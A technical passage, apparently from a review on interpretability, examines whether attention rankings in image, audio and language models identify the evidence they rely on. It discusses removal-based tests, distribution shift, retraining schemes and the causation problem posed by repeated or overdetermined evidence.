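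In *When Text Matters*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention depends on the question or goes to the same places every time. They took 300 images from each of four benchmarks, with two questions per image, and divided each image into eight regions. They hid one region at a time throughout the language model and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. They used this drop as the region's importance for that question and compared it with the region's rank by attention from the text at each layer.

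A control experiment swapped the two questions. Suppose one question is about the price on a sign and the other is about the colour of a car. If attention for the car question ranks the regions that matter for the price just as well as attention for the price question does, it reflects the image in general rather than the question. In the early layers, attention agreed only weakly with importance, and using the matching question made little difference. At intermediate depths, the agreement was much stronger and using the matching question helped much more. The control also helps rule out a fixed position bias, which would affect both questions equally.

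This pattern also appeared in pruning in three models, including two from the more recent Qwen3-VL family. Kang and colleagues first used the vision encoder (the network that turns the image into tokens) to choose candidate tokens, then used attention from the text to make the final selection at a later layer. When they dropped 80% of the tokens, selecting a quarter of the way through the language model preserved 84.9% of performance, compared with 92.8% halfway through and 90.7% three quarters of the way through. Selecting later means keeping fewer tokens for the same amount of computation, so these figures do not measure the quality of attention alone.

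*Evading Visual Aphasia* (2026) finds that FastV's early attention ranking carries some useful signal but places between 50 and 90 important image tokens per example too low.

### What happens with several images?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RI-Prune*, tested pruning on questions that require several images. They compared FastV with VisionZip, which ranks tokens by attention inside the vision encoder and prunes them before the language model starts. To check whether the kept tokens mattered, they measured how each token affected the model's score for the correct answer before softmax turns scores into probabilities. They hid tokens by replacing their vectors with zeros, and used two measures:

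- Leave-One-In hides every image token, restores one and records how much the score rises.
- Leave-One-Deletion starts with every image token, hides one and records how much the score falls.

A token's Leave-One-In value is how much the score rises when that token alone is restored to an input with no image tokens. If the score rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the value is 0.3. Its Leave-One-Deletion value is how much the score falls when that token alone is removed from the full set. If the score falls from 5.0 to 4.9, the value is 0.1. Lee and colleagues added up these values for the tokens each method kept and subtracted the total for the same number of random tokens. With 4.6% of the tokens kept, FastV and VisionZip were only slightly better than random on either measure.

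These totals count each token's effect separately. Two tokens that show the same letter could both score highly even though keeping the second adds little, so a set with a higher total does not necessarily lead to better answers. The study's accuracy results are more favourable to attention than the totals are. When Qwen2.5-VL kept 4.6% of tokens, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 40.1% with random pruning, 44.9% with FastV and 46.8% with VisionZip, compared with 63.1% for the unpruned model.

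Not all of that advantage comes from the rankings. FastV lets the first layers process each full image before it drops any tokens, and the study matched the methods only on the average number of tokens per layer. VisionZip doesn't do this, but it merges some tokens instead of discarding them, which may preserve information that random pruning loses.

Here too, attention depended on position, and the first and last images received disproportionately more than those in the middle. As the number of images grew, attention was divided more evenly among them, so it became a weaker indication of which image mattered. Lee and colleagues' own method, which does not use attention, scored 50.7% when it kept an equal share of tokens from each image and 48.8% when it chose tokens from all the images as a single pool.

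FastV's losses to random pruning are therefore good evidence that attention at layer 2 is a poor guide to which image tokens to keep, but weak evidence against attention in general. A stronger test would rank the image tokens by the attention they receive from the question's words in the middle layers, drop the lowest-ranked ones at layer 2, and compare the result with keeping random tokens that have the same spread across the image. It would also report accuracy with no image tokens, to show how much a good selection could help.

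## Can accuracy fall because the altered input is unnatural?

Accuracy can fall because an altered input is unlike anything in the model's training data, even if the removed part held no evidence. Comparing with random removal corrects for this only if both removals disturb the model equally, and matching the length of the removed parts does not guarantee that. In one case Basu and Chakraborty tested, attention went from much better than random to slightly worse when the removal method changed.

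### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose removing part of each input lowers accuracy by L percentage points. As a simplification, we can write L = E + S, where E is the loss from missing evidence and S is the loss from distribution shift. Cutting a bark out of a recording adds to E, and if the cut leaves a click, the click adds to S. Gaps in a sentence also add to S.

The selectivity gap is the loss from top-attended removal minus the loss from random removal, so

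selectivity gap = (E_top − E_random) + (S_top − S_random)

Only the first bracket is about evidence. The second is zero if both removals cause the same shift damage, and the measured accuracies don't show whether they do. In the earlier hypothetical example, top-attended removal lowered accuracy by 20 points and random removal by 8. All of these splits fit those losses:

| Assumption | E_top | S_top | E_random | S_random | Gap from evidence | Gap from shift |
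|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shift damage | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| More from top-attended removal | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| More from random removal | 17 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 15 | −3 |

In practice, the two losses aren't simply additive. A click may not affect the answer when the whole bark is present, but may change it when only half the bark is left. Accuracy also has a floor of about 25% on four-choice questions, the level reached by guessing. If a harsh removal method lowers accuracy after random removal to 35%, even a perfect ranking can produce a gap of only about 10 points. Distribution shift can therefore make attention look either more or less selective than it is.

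### Equal duration, unequal damage

Suppose a ten-second clip contains four seconds of silence, and the model's attention favours sound over silence. Removing the top-attended 30% of the clip takes out three seconds of sound. Removing a random 30% takes out, on average, 1.8 seconds of sound and 1.2 seconds of silence.

If the experimenter removes parts by silencing them, those 1.2 seconds don't change. Suppose each second of silenced sound lowers accuracy by 2 points just by making the clip less natural. Top-attended removal then lowers accuracy by 6 points and random removal by 3.6, a gap of 2.4 points before counting any effect of lost evidence. A difference of this size could explain some of the gaps in the audio test by Xiao and colleagues.

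The evidence bracket is also affected. If the evidence could be anywhere in the six seconds of sound, top-attended removal takes out half the evidence on average, compared with 30% for random removal, even if attention only separates sound from silence.

Cutting the parts out instead of silencing them leaves seven seconds in every case, but the proportion of sound varies. Sound fills 60% of the intact clip and, on average, 60% of the clip after random removal. It fills 43% after top-attended removal and 86% after low-attention removal.

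In a fairer control for this clip, the three random seconds would come only from the parts that contain sound, or from parts about as loud as the attended ones.

Abrupt edges can also cause unequal damage. Silencing a stretch that starts mid-bark cuts the signal abruptly from loud to silent, while the change is barely noticeable in a quiet stretch. If attention favours loud sound, removing the top-attended parts will tend to leave sharper edges. Shifting the whole pattern of removed blocks, as described earlier, equalizes the number of edges but not their sharpness. Fading the sound out and back in would soften the edges.

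Cutting out part of a recording moves everything after it forward, so the location of the cut matters. Cutting the first two seconds from the street recording moves the remaining 104 or so positions forward by 26 places, whereas cutting the last two seconds moves nothing. If attention tends to be higher at one end of a recording, removing the top-attended parts will displace a different amount of sound than removing the low-attention parts, which could affect accuracy on questions about order or timing.

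### What does each removal method leave behind?

Cutting out parts of an input adds nothing to it, but shortens it and joins parts that were not adjacent. Madsen and colleagues instead replaced each removed word with a mask token, because the length of a text also carries information.

Replacing audio with silence keeps the timing intact. It is like painting over part of an image with one colour, and in image experiments the choice of colour can greatly affect accuracy. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones and ranked the pixels by gradient. When they kept only the two top-ranked pixels out of 784, accuracy was 99.5% if they filled the rest with the dataset's average value and 78.7% if they used the image's darkest value.

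Filling the replaced pixels with the brightest value reversed the result. In one image of a 1, the classifier still answered "1" when the lowest-ranked 90% of pixels were set to the average value, but it answered "0" when they were set to the brightest value, although the same central white pixels remained. When the highest-ranked 90% were replaced, it answered "0" with the average value and "1" with the brightest. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the answer depended on whether the edge between light and dark survived.

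They also found the reversal in a model that detects singing in recordings. The reversal may not carry over fully to attention. Their gradients were calculated from the correct label and, unlike attention weights, have a sign, so a filler can push the output towards that label or away from it. This probably also explains why replacing the lowest-ranked tenth of pixels in a ten-digit version raised accuracy from 99.0% to 99.6%.

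Replacing a sound with noise avoids sudden silence, and the noise can match the original sound's loudness. But a burst of noise may resemble rain or applause, and the model may then respond as it would to those sounds.

Replacing the removed part with material from other examples can be especially harmful, even though it seems more natural because every piece is real. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) replaced random patches of photographs and measured how much of the classifier's confidence in its original answer remained. Confidence fell steeply when the patches came from other photographs. They explain that each patch is familiar to the model but contradicts what is left of the original picture.

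Confidence fell least when an image-generating diffusion model filled the holes to match their surroundings. But if a dog's head is removed and its body is left visible, the model may well draw a new head, restoring the evidence the experimenter meant to remove.

The choice of filler affected the classifier's remaining confidence more than the number or shape of the patches did. The loss of confidence also depended on how the classifier had been trained. With patches of average colour, one network's confidence soon fell. Another network with the same architecture, whose training included heavily altered images, kept high confidence in the right answer even when much of the picture was gone. People therefore can't judge by eye whether an altered input will disrupt a model.

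#### Blocking attention instead

Blocking attention adds no clicks to the audio and doesn't shift any sounds in time, but it can still create unfamiliar conditions inside the model. If a position gives 90% of its attention to the bark, blocking the bark forces the other weights to grow tenfold so that they sum to 1 again. Blocking the most-attended positions always removes at least as much attention as blocking the same number of random ones, so the design of the test makes the disturbance unequal between the two conditions.

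This damage may be mild for image transformers. Blücher and colleagues dropped patches inside such a model, which has much the same effect as blocking attention to them in every layer. The model's remaining confidence and internal activations were close to those it produced when the patches were filled in by diffusion instead. Their study did not include audio or language models.

### The same words under two removal methods

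Basu and Chakraborty tested how much the removal method changes a comparison with random sets. They ran a keep test, which retained only the 20% of tokens with the most attention, on seven language models and 500 texts from each of four English datasets. For each text, they calculated the win rate against 50 random sets of the same size.

They removed the other tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out tokens that point to a particular answer. In the short film review mentioned earlier, attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive", and the model's score for "positive" is 0.78 on the full text. Deletion leaves only those two words, and the score is 0.72. Replacement gives "gorgeous a seductive an", and the score is 0.61. With no text at all it is 0.50, so the share of the original signal that survives is

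deletion: (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

replacement: (0.61 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.39

The win rate for the same two words falls from 92% to 68%.

The change was sometimes much larger across whole datasets. The table shows some of attention's win rates, in percent. SST-2 contains short film reviews, and IMDB contains long ones. The task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

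| Model | Dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | e-SNLI | 85.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.2 | IMDB | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1 | IMDB | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| GPT-2 | SST-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 |

With Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, deleting words suggests that attention identifies the important ones, but replacing words suggests that it does slightly worse than chance. With Qwen, both methods suggest that attention identifies the important words, which makes that conclusion more credible.

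Changes this large were unusual. Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the result changed by less than 5 points in 17 and by more than 10 in only four, all of which involved one of the two Llama models. In five combinations, the change moved the result across 55%, the study's threshold for positive evidence.

Whether replacement or deletion gave the higher win rate also varied. On IMDB, replacement did for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, whereas replacement preserves its length.

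#### Do matched random sets cancel the shift?

Basu and Chakraborty say that their procedure controls for distribution shift without changing the model. Comparing against random sets of equal size does help. In a separate test on written reasoning, the selected steps beat random ones only 19% of the time, even though removing them from one model's answers to commonsense questions gave a high comprehensiveness score of 0.95. Most of that score came from damage that removing almost any steps would cause, or from evidence spread over many steps.

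The Llama-3.2 result suggests that comparing sets of equal size does not fully control for the shift caused by unnatural input. If it did, the win rate would depend only on the evidence in the kept words, and changing the removal method should make little difference, but it changed the win rate by 44 points. Near-ties are unlikely to explain this, because the attended sets' advantage under deletion was 3.77 standard deviations of the random results.

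The model's general difficulty with replaced words can't explain the reversal either. A gradient ranking for the same model and dataset had win rates of 83.7% under deletion and 83.4% under replacement, so the reversal was specific to the words that attention selected. Perhaps attention favoured tokens that separate the two sentences, which would help most when deletion has destroyed the rest of the structure, but the study did not test this.

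Part of the difference may also lie in E. A stray "nobody" from another text can change how two sentences relate, so replacement may add misleading evidence as well as remove the original. Replacement also shifts the input away from ordinary text. "Gorgeous a seductive an" is made of ordinary words but is no more an ordinary sentence than "gorgeous seductive".

These keep tests altered 80% of each text, so the removal method would probably matter less at a budget of 5% or 30%. Still, they show that matching the amount removed does not rule out unequal damage. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from both methods and treating any disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This is good advice for the audio test too, where silencing and cutting would be easy to compare.

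### Retraining on the altered inputs

Another approach is to make altered inputs familiar to the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Rank the parts of every training and test example.
2. Remove the top-ranked share from all of them.
3. Train a new model on the altered training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test examples, and compare it with that of a model trained and tested after random removal.

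The new model has learned from examples with gaps, so a gap alone should no longer reduce its accuracy. But it is a different model and may learn to use evidence that the original did not, so ROAR measures how much information is left in the data, not how much the original model used.

In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a review calls a movie great and says the writer really liked it. A model retrained with "great" masked can still get the right answer from "liked". High accuracy after retraining can therefore mean either that the ranking of words was poor or that the remaining words gave the same evidence as the masked ones.

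Their method, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the ranking after each round of removal and retraining. Once "great" is gone, the new model has to rely on "liked", and a faithful ranking should put it near the top for the next round. They tested the method on an artificial task with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and those four carried largely the same information. Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

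Madsen and colleagues then tested attention and three gradient-based rankings on eight text datasets. No ranking was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on the model and the task. They tested attention only in recurrent models, because transformers have no single attention ranking.

Retraining takes a lot of compute because nine removal budgets with five training runs each require 45 models for every ranking and dataset. Madsen and colleagues could do this with small models but expected it to be difficult with large language models. Recursive ROAR also moves further from the original model with each round. If each round removes 10% of the text, rankings from five successive models determine which half is removed first.

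#### When the gaps give away the answer

When a model is retrained on inputs with parts removed according to an attention ranking, the removals themselves can reveal the class. If removing the top-attended audio always leaves a two-second gap in a bark and a half-second gap in a chirp, the new model can learn to tell dogs from birds by the length of the gap. Accuracy then stays high, and the ranking looks worse at identifying important inputs than it is.

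Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), describe another distortion. They removed 90% of the pixels in three image datasets, starting with the highest-ranked, and retrained the classifiers. All three gradient-based rankings they tested looked worse than random. They attribute this to the rankings' negative scores, which mark pixels that support a different answer. For example, a dog's fur might count more towards "wolf" than "dog". Removing the highest-ranked pixels first leaves these pixels in place, and the retrained classifier can use them to recognize the dog.

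Attention weights are never negative, so this problem does not directly affect attention rankings. Repeated evidence and information leaked through the shape of the gaps still affect them.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping only the top-ranked parts instead of removing them, and fine-tuning the original model on these altered inputs instead of training a new one. Their fastest version updates only the final classification layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. This leaves most of the original model unchanged, but the earlier layers still receive inputs they were not trained on, so the fine-tuning can correct only part of the resulting drop in accuracy.

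Cai and colleagues' evidence that the new tests work is partly circular. They expected integrated gradients to be the best of the three rankings on theoretical grounds, and they treat its first place on all three small datasets as support for the tests. The tests also fill removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may give it an advantage. On a larger dataset, integrated gradients did well with a convolutional network but hardly better than random with an image transformer. Cai and colleagues attribute the poor result to integrated gradients rather than to the tests. They may be right, but it should still count as evidence against the tests, since they counted the results they expected as evidence in favour.

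### Fine-tuning on random gaps

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoid leaks by fine-tuning a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed. The choice of parts doesn't depend on any ranking, so it can't reveal the answer, and the same copy can be used to test every ranking.

The test then never removes more than the copy has learned to handle. Suppose fine-tuning removed up to 10% of each recording, or 13 of the street recording's 130 positions. If the experimenter selects the 26 most-attended positions and plans to remove a random half, the test removes all 13, which is within the limit. If the experimenter selects 65 positions, half would be about 32, which is over the limit, so the test removes only 13.

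This limit also helps show how much evidence there is. If the bark fills exactly the top 26 positions, the test removes 13 positions of bark. If 65 positions are selected, the test still removes 13, but only about five are bark, so accuracy should fall less. The loss is therefore largest when the selection matches the evidence. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized classifier whose inputs fall into distinct levels of importance.

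To check the method, they took a reasonable ranking and added increasing amounts of random noise to it. More noise should make a ranking worse, so the correct order is known. They then correlated each test's accuracy losses with that order. A correlation of −1 means the test ordered the rankings perfectly, and +1 means it reversed the order.

| Images and ranking | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
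|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal tended to score noisier maps higher, and retraining made this worse. F-Fidelity ranked the maps in roughly the right order. In the other three rows, removing only part of the selection was enough without fine-tuning, and this change takes much less computation.

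The results on time series, which are closer to sound, were mixed. Zheng and colleagues used recurrent networks to recognize human activities from 17 sensors and to detect faults in boilers. On the activity data, every method recovered the overall order. On the boiler data, every method scored nearly perfectly when it removed the top-ranked time steps, but when it kept them, ordinary removal scored 0.22, ROAR 0.36, partial removal 0.53 and F-Fidelity 0.86, where +1 is perfect. For recurrent text classifiers, ordinary removal already gave nearly perfect results at individual budgets.

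Distribution shift was a serious problem in some of the image tests and in the boiler keep test, but negligible in the text tests. None of these experiments ranked inputs by attention weights. Telling a sound ranking from a noisy one is also easier than telling two plausible rankings apart.

F-Fidelity also tests a fine-tuned copy. Basu and Chakraborty point out that someone auditing a model in use wants to know about that model, not about a version that has learned to cope with gaps. The fine-tuned copy may not be fully used to the gaps in the test either. Removing 13 positions from a single two-second bark leaves a much denser gap than removing 13 from across the whole recording, so the number of missing positions matches the fine-tuning but their arrangement doesn't.

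### Combining removal from both ends

Blücher and colleagues propose symmetric relevance gain, the score that Lan and colleagues used, because it depends less on the filler. They do not retrain the model or look for a harmless filler.

Let R be the area under the confidence curve for random removal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let M be the area when the highest-ranked parts go first, and L the area when the lowest-ranked parts go first. A good ranking makes M smaller than R and L larger than R:

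most-first gain = R − M

least-first gain = L − R

symmetric relevance gain = (R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

If a harsh filler gives R = 0.2, the most-first gain can be at most 0.2 and the least-first gain at most 0.8. If a gentle filler gives R = 0.7, these limits are 0.7 and 0.3. Each one-sided score therefore depends on the filler, but the limit on their sum is always 1.

Blücher and colleagues compared five explanation methods and a random order in 40 set-ups (five fillers, four patch sizes and two classifiers). Most-first removal produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and least-first removal produced 23, so someone promoting a particular method could look for a set-up that favoured it. In the harshest set-ups, random order beat established methods in both most-first and least-first removal. Symmetric relevance gain produced seven different rankings, and the remaining disagreements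 were between neighbouring or low-placed methods.

Consistency across fillers helps when comparing several explanation methods, but it doesn't prove that the shared ranking is correct. Using the earlier split, the difference between low-attention and top-attended removal is (E_top − E_low) + (S_top − S_low). Taking this difference cancels the random curve, but S_top − S_low remains if the two removals damage the input unequally.

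In the clip with four seconds of silence, comparing with low-attention removal instead would make the problem worse. Silencing the three least-attended seconds changes nothing, so S_low is zero, while S_top is still 6 points. Shift therefore accounts for 6 points of the difference, up from 2.4 in the comparison with random removal. A random control that removes equally loud sound deals with this bias more directly when the aim is to test whether a single attention ranking beats chance, and it requires no retraining.

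## Can a model rely on evidence whose removal changes little?

A model can rely on evidence whose removal changes little when other evidence supports the same answer. If a dog barks four times in a recording, a model may need a bark to answer "a dog", but removing one bark leaves three others. The selectivity gap can then be zero even though attention is highest on the right sounds. The gap depends on where the evidence falls in the recording as well as on how good the attention ranking is.

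### Where the evidence falls

Evidence can be confined to one part of the input, such as a single bark in a street recording. *SpotSound* (2026) introduces SpotSound-Bench, a benchmark for locating short sounds in long recordings. The recordings last 54.2 seconds on average, and the target sounds last 3.9 seconds.

Evidence can also repeat, so that any one copy is enough. If a dog barks every few seconds, a model can recognize it from any of the barks.

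Evidence can also accumulate over the whole recording. A listener may recognize a regional accent from slight cues in dozens of words, none of which is convincing alone. Serrano and Smith suspected repetition in their text classifiers, and Xiao and colleagues caution that acoustic evidence may be spread over time.

In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight audio language models on whole clips, on no audio, and on fragments made by cutting each clip into two to five equal parts. On average, the models answered 22% to 30% of the questions in three benchmarks correctly with the whole clip but wrongly without audio. For about 96% of those questions, at least one fragment alone was also enough for a correct answer. Foo and colleagues conclude that much of the useful information is localized.

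That count overstates how often one fragment is enough, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that guessed independently among four options on five fragments would get at least one right 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The count also can't separate evidence in one place from repeated evidence, because one fragment can be enough in both cases.

Their average scores are more informative. The table shows accuracy in percent on MMAU. The last column is the share of the audio's benefit that remains with half a clip. For speech, this share is (57.5 − 39.5) / (67.2 − 39.5), or 65%.

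| Questions about | Whole clip | Half a clip | No audio | Benefit remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 67.2 | 57.5 | 39.5 | 65% |
| Sound | 72.8 | 68.3 | 47.2 | 82% |
| Music | 65.9 | 64.6 | 47.1 | 93% |

If the evidence were always in one place, only one of the two halves would contain it, and about 50% of the benefit would remain on average. If both halves always contained a copy, all of the benefit would remain. The music questions are therefore close to full repetition, and the speech questions are closer to having evidence in one place. Evidence that accumulates over the audio could also produce any of these figures, depending on how soon extra audio stops helping.

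The arrangement of the evidence also depends on the model. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of a classifier's confidence. They found an average of 7 to 13 such sets per photograph, depending on the classifier, each with about 6 to 9 patches. The sets can overlap, so the number of sets is not the number of separate copies of the evidence.

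Most of the convolutional networks could use any of several small sets of patches, which Jiang and colleagues call disjunctive behaviour. Most of the transformers were more compositional, meaning that they added up evidence from more patches and their confidence fell gradually as patches disappeared. The photographs were the same, so the difference came from the networks, and much of it came from normalization, the step that rescales a network's internal values. When Jiang and colleagues replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, another common kind, the number of partial sets of patches that kept at least half the confidence fell by nearly 80%.

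### A recording with 20 segments

A simple model shows how repeated evidence affects the selectivity gap. Suppose a recording has 20 equal segments, m of which contain evidence, and attention ranks every segment with evidence above every segment without it. Accuracy is 0.90 if at least one evidence segment survives removal and 0.25, chance with four options, if none does. Removing segments has no other effect on accuracy.

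If the experimenter removes the k most-attended segments, accuracy drops to 0.25 as soon as k reaches m. Random removal has this effect only if its k segments happen to include all m evidence segments. There are C(20, k) ways to choose k segments from 20. In the choices that include all the evidence, the other k − m segments come from the 20 − m without evidence, so the probability is

P = C(20 − m, k − m) / C(20, k)

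This is the hypergeometric formula, which gives probabilities for drawing items without putting them back. With four evidence segments and a budget of 30% (six segments), P = C(16, 2) / C(20, 6) = 120 / 38,760 ≈ 0.003. Multiplying the chances one evidence segment at a time gives the same answer: 6/20 × 5/19 × 4/18 × 3/17.

Average accuracy after random removal is 0.90 − 0.65P. The selectivity gap is therefore zero when k is smaller than m, and 0.65 × (1 − P) otherwise.

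| Budget | P, one evidence segment | Gap | P, four | Gap | P, twelve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.618 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.585 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.455 | 0.003 | 0.648 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.043 | 0.622 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.260 | 0.102 | 0.584 | below 0.001 | 0.650 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.130 | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.014 | 0.641 |

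With one evidence segment, the gap is largest at 5% and then shrinks. With four, it is zero at 5% and 10% but about 0.65 at 30%. With twelve, it is zero at every budget up to 50%, although accuracy would fall to 0.25 if all twelve were removed. In the twelve-segment case, a test at the four budgets used in the audio test (5%, 10%, 30% and 50%) would therefore show no sign that the model depended on the sound it attended to.

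### When every segment adds a little

Now suppose that all 20 segments contribute equally, so each adds 0.65 / 20, or 0.0325, to accuracy. Removing any k segments lowers accuracy to 0.90 − 0.0325k. With half the segments removed, accuracy is 0.575 whether they were the top-attended ones or chosen at random. The gap between top-attended and random removal is zero at every budget, even though accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.25 when all the segments are removed.

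If accuracy depends only on how many segments are left, removing one set of segments has the same effect as removing any other set of the same size, even if accuracy doesn't fall in a straight line. The gap between the two removals is then zero, which correctly measures selectivity because no segment matters more than another. A zero gap doesn't show that the model ignores the recording.

When evidence accumulates slightly unevenly across segments, the gaps are small. Suppose the ten most-attended segments add 0.04 each and the other ten add 0.025 each. The gap is then 0.008 at 5% removal, 0.015 at 10%, 0.045 at 30% and 0.075 at 50%. Xiao and colleagues found gaps of similar size in their audio test.

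A mixture of questions could also produce small gaps. If a tenth of the questions depend on one segment and the model can answer the rest from the text, the gaps are 0.062, 0.059, 0.046 and 0.033. These gaps shrink as the budget grows, while those from uneven accumulation increase. In the audio test, the largest gap came at 50%, in the variant with the attention loss. This fits repeated or accumulating evidence better than evidence in one place, but the hint is weak because the test had only about 120 questions.

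### Reading the whole curve

Testing a single removal budget cannot show whether a model ignores the evidence or has other copies of it. At a 5% budget, a model that uses evidence repeated twelve times in the recording scores 0.90 after top-attended, random and low-attention removal. A model that ignores the recording and answers from the question alone also scores 0.90 in all three cases. Removing the whole recording distinguishes the two models, because the first model's score falls to 0.25 and the second's stays at 0.90. This needs only one extra run per question.

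The curves between 0% and 100% can show how the evidence is arranged:

- With evidence in one place, accuracy drops at once under top-attended removal and declines in a straight line under random removal.
- With repeated evidence, top-attended removal has no effect until it has taken every copy, and then accuracy drops sharply. Under random removal, the fall comes later and is more gradual.
- With evenly accumulating evidence, the curves fall together.

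These shapes are clearest for a single question. Averaging over questions with different numbers of copies turns several sharp drops into a gentle slope, which can look like accumulation. But if the copies rank highly, the curve for random removal is still above the one for top-attended removal.

### If either bark is enough, is either a cause?

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis's 1973 definition was roughly that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, or without Billy's, so its breaking depends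 on neither throw, even though it would not have broken if neither had thrown.

A model can rely on evidence whose removal changes little when its answer is overdetermined. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes overdetermination, in its common sense, as two or more distinct sets of causes that are each sufficient for the outcome. Two barks can overdetermine the answer "a dog" in this way. The model would still give that answer if either bark were removed, so removing them one at a time fails to show that it relies on them.

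Lewis thought that such cases could not settle which theory of causation is right, because people have no clear judgement about them. Others accept that neither throw is a cause. The Federal Court of Australia's talk *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility* argues that an event causes an outcome only if it was necessary for that outcome. On that view, the removal test correctly shows that neither bark caused the model's answer.

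Several theories count both throws as causes, and each suggests a different experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock proposes supposing that Billy does not throw and then asking whether the breaking depends on Suzy's throw. For the recording, this means removing the second bark, then comparing the results with and without the first.

Under the NESS test from legal theory, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Richard Wright proposed the test under this name in 1985, and *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces it to earlier work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie. An experimenter could look for a part of the recording that is enough to produce the answer, such as the first bark with some traffic noise, and then check whether that part is still enough without the bark.

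Andreas and Guenther (2022) instead start with a model of the situation that does not settle whether the effect occurs, then ask whether adding the cause makes it occur. A keep test is similar because it starts with little or no sound and adds the bark.

Which notion to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to shorten recordings without changing the answers needs to know which parts are necessary, and can drop one of the two barks. Finding out what sounds the model responds to requires a test that can find both barks.

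#### Redundancy inside the network

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies this problem to experiments that disable parts of a neural network. If two neurons each push a later neuron close to its maximum, disabling either has little effect, and a search that tests them one at a time can miss both. However, Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. When several components support the same output, their effects usually add up, so disabling any one of them has a measurable effect.

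The same may be true of repeated sounds. Suppose the log-odds of "a dog", log(p / (1 − p)), are −1.1 with no barks, and each bark adds 2. The probability is then 0.25 with no barks, 0.71 with one, 0.95 with two, 0.993 with three and 0.999 with four. Removing one of the four barks lowers the probability by only 0.006, and accuracy would hardly change. But the log-odds fall by 2, a quarter of the combined effect of the four barks. A test that scores log-odds could detect the effect of a repeated bark that a test based on accuracy misses. The log-odds test would still miss a repeated bark if the model registers only whether there was any bark.

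Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. In the preemption version of the story, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's reaches it. Language models contain such backups, including attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables others.

A backup sound could make a correct attention ranking look worse than a random one. Suppose a recording of 20 segments has two barks in separate segments. The model uses the second bark only when the first is missing, so the first gets the most attention and the second gets little. At a budget of 30%, top-attended removal takes the first bark but not the second, and accuracy stays at 0.90. Random removal takes both barks with probability 6/20 × 5/19, or 0.079, which lowers average accuracy to 0.849. The selectivity gap is −0.05, although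 attention was highest on the bark the model used. Recomputing the ranking after each removal would help, because the second bark should then get more attention. Recursive ROAR also recomputes its ranking, but retrains the model each time.

### Removing segments together

Joint removal takes out several segments at once to test whether they matter as a group. It directly addresses repetition, but the number of groups grows quickly. A recording with 20 segments has 190 pairs, 4,845 groups of four and 125,970 groups of twelve.

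Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. It could remove the segment whose removal does the most damage, then repeat with the segments that remain. This works if the copies' effects add up. But if any one of four barks is enough on its own, removing the first three changes nothing, and the search has no basis for choosing a bark over a car.

A listener or a sound detector can narrow the search by marking every bark so that the experimenter can remove them all together. This requires guessing what the evidence is. Top-attended removal also removes a group of inputs together, in this case those that receive the most attention, and it works if the budget is large enough to include every copy.

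### Keeping one segment at a time

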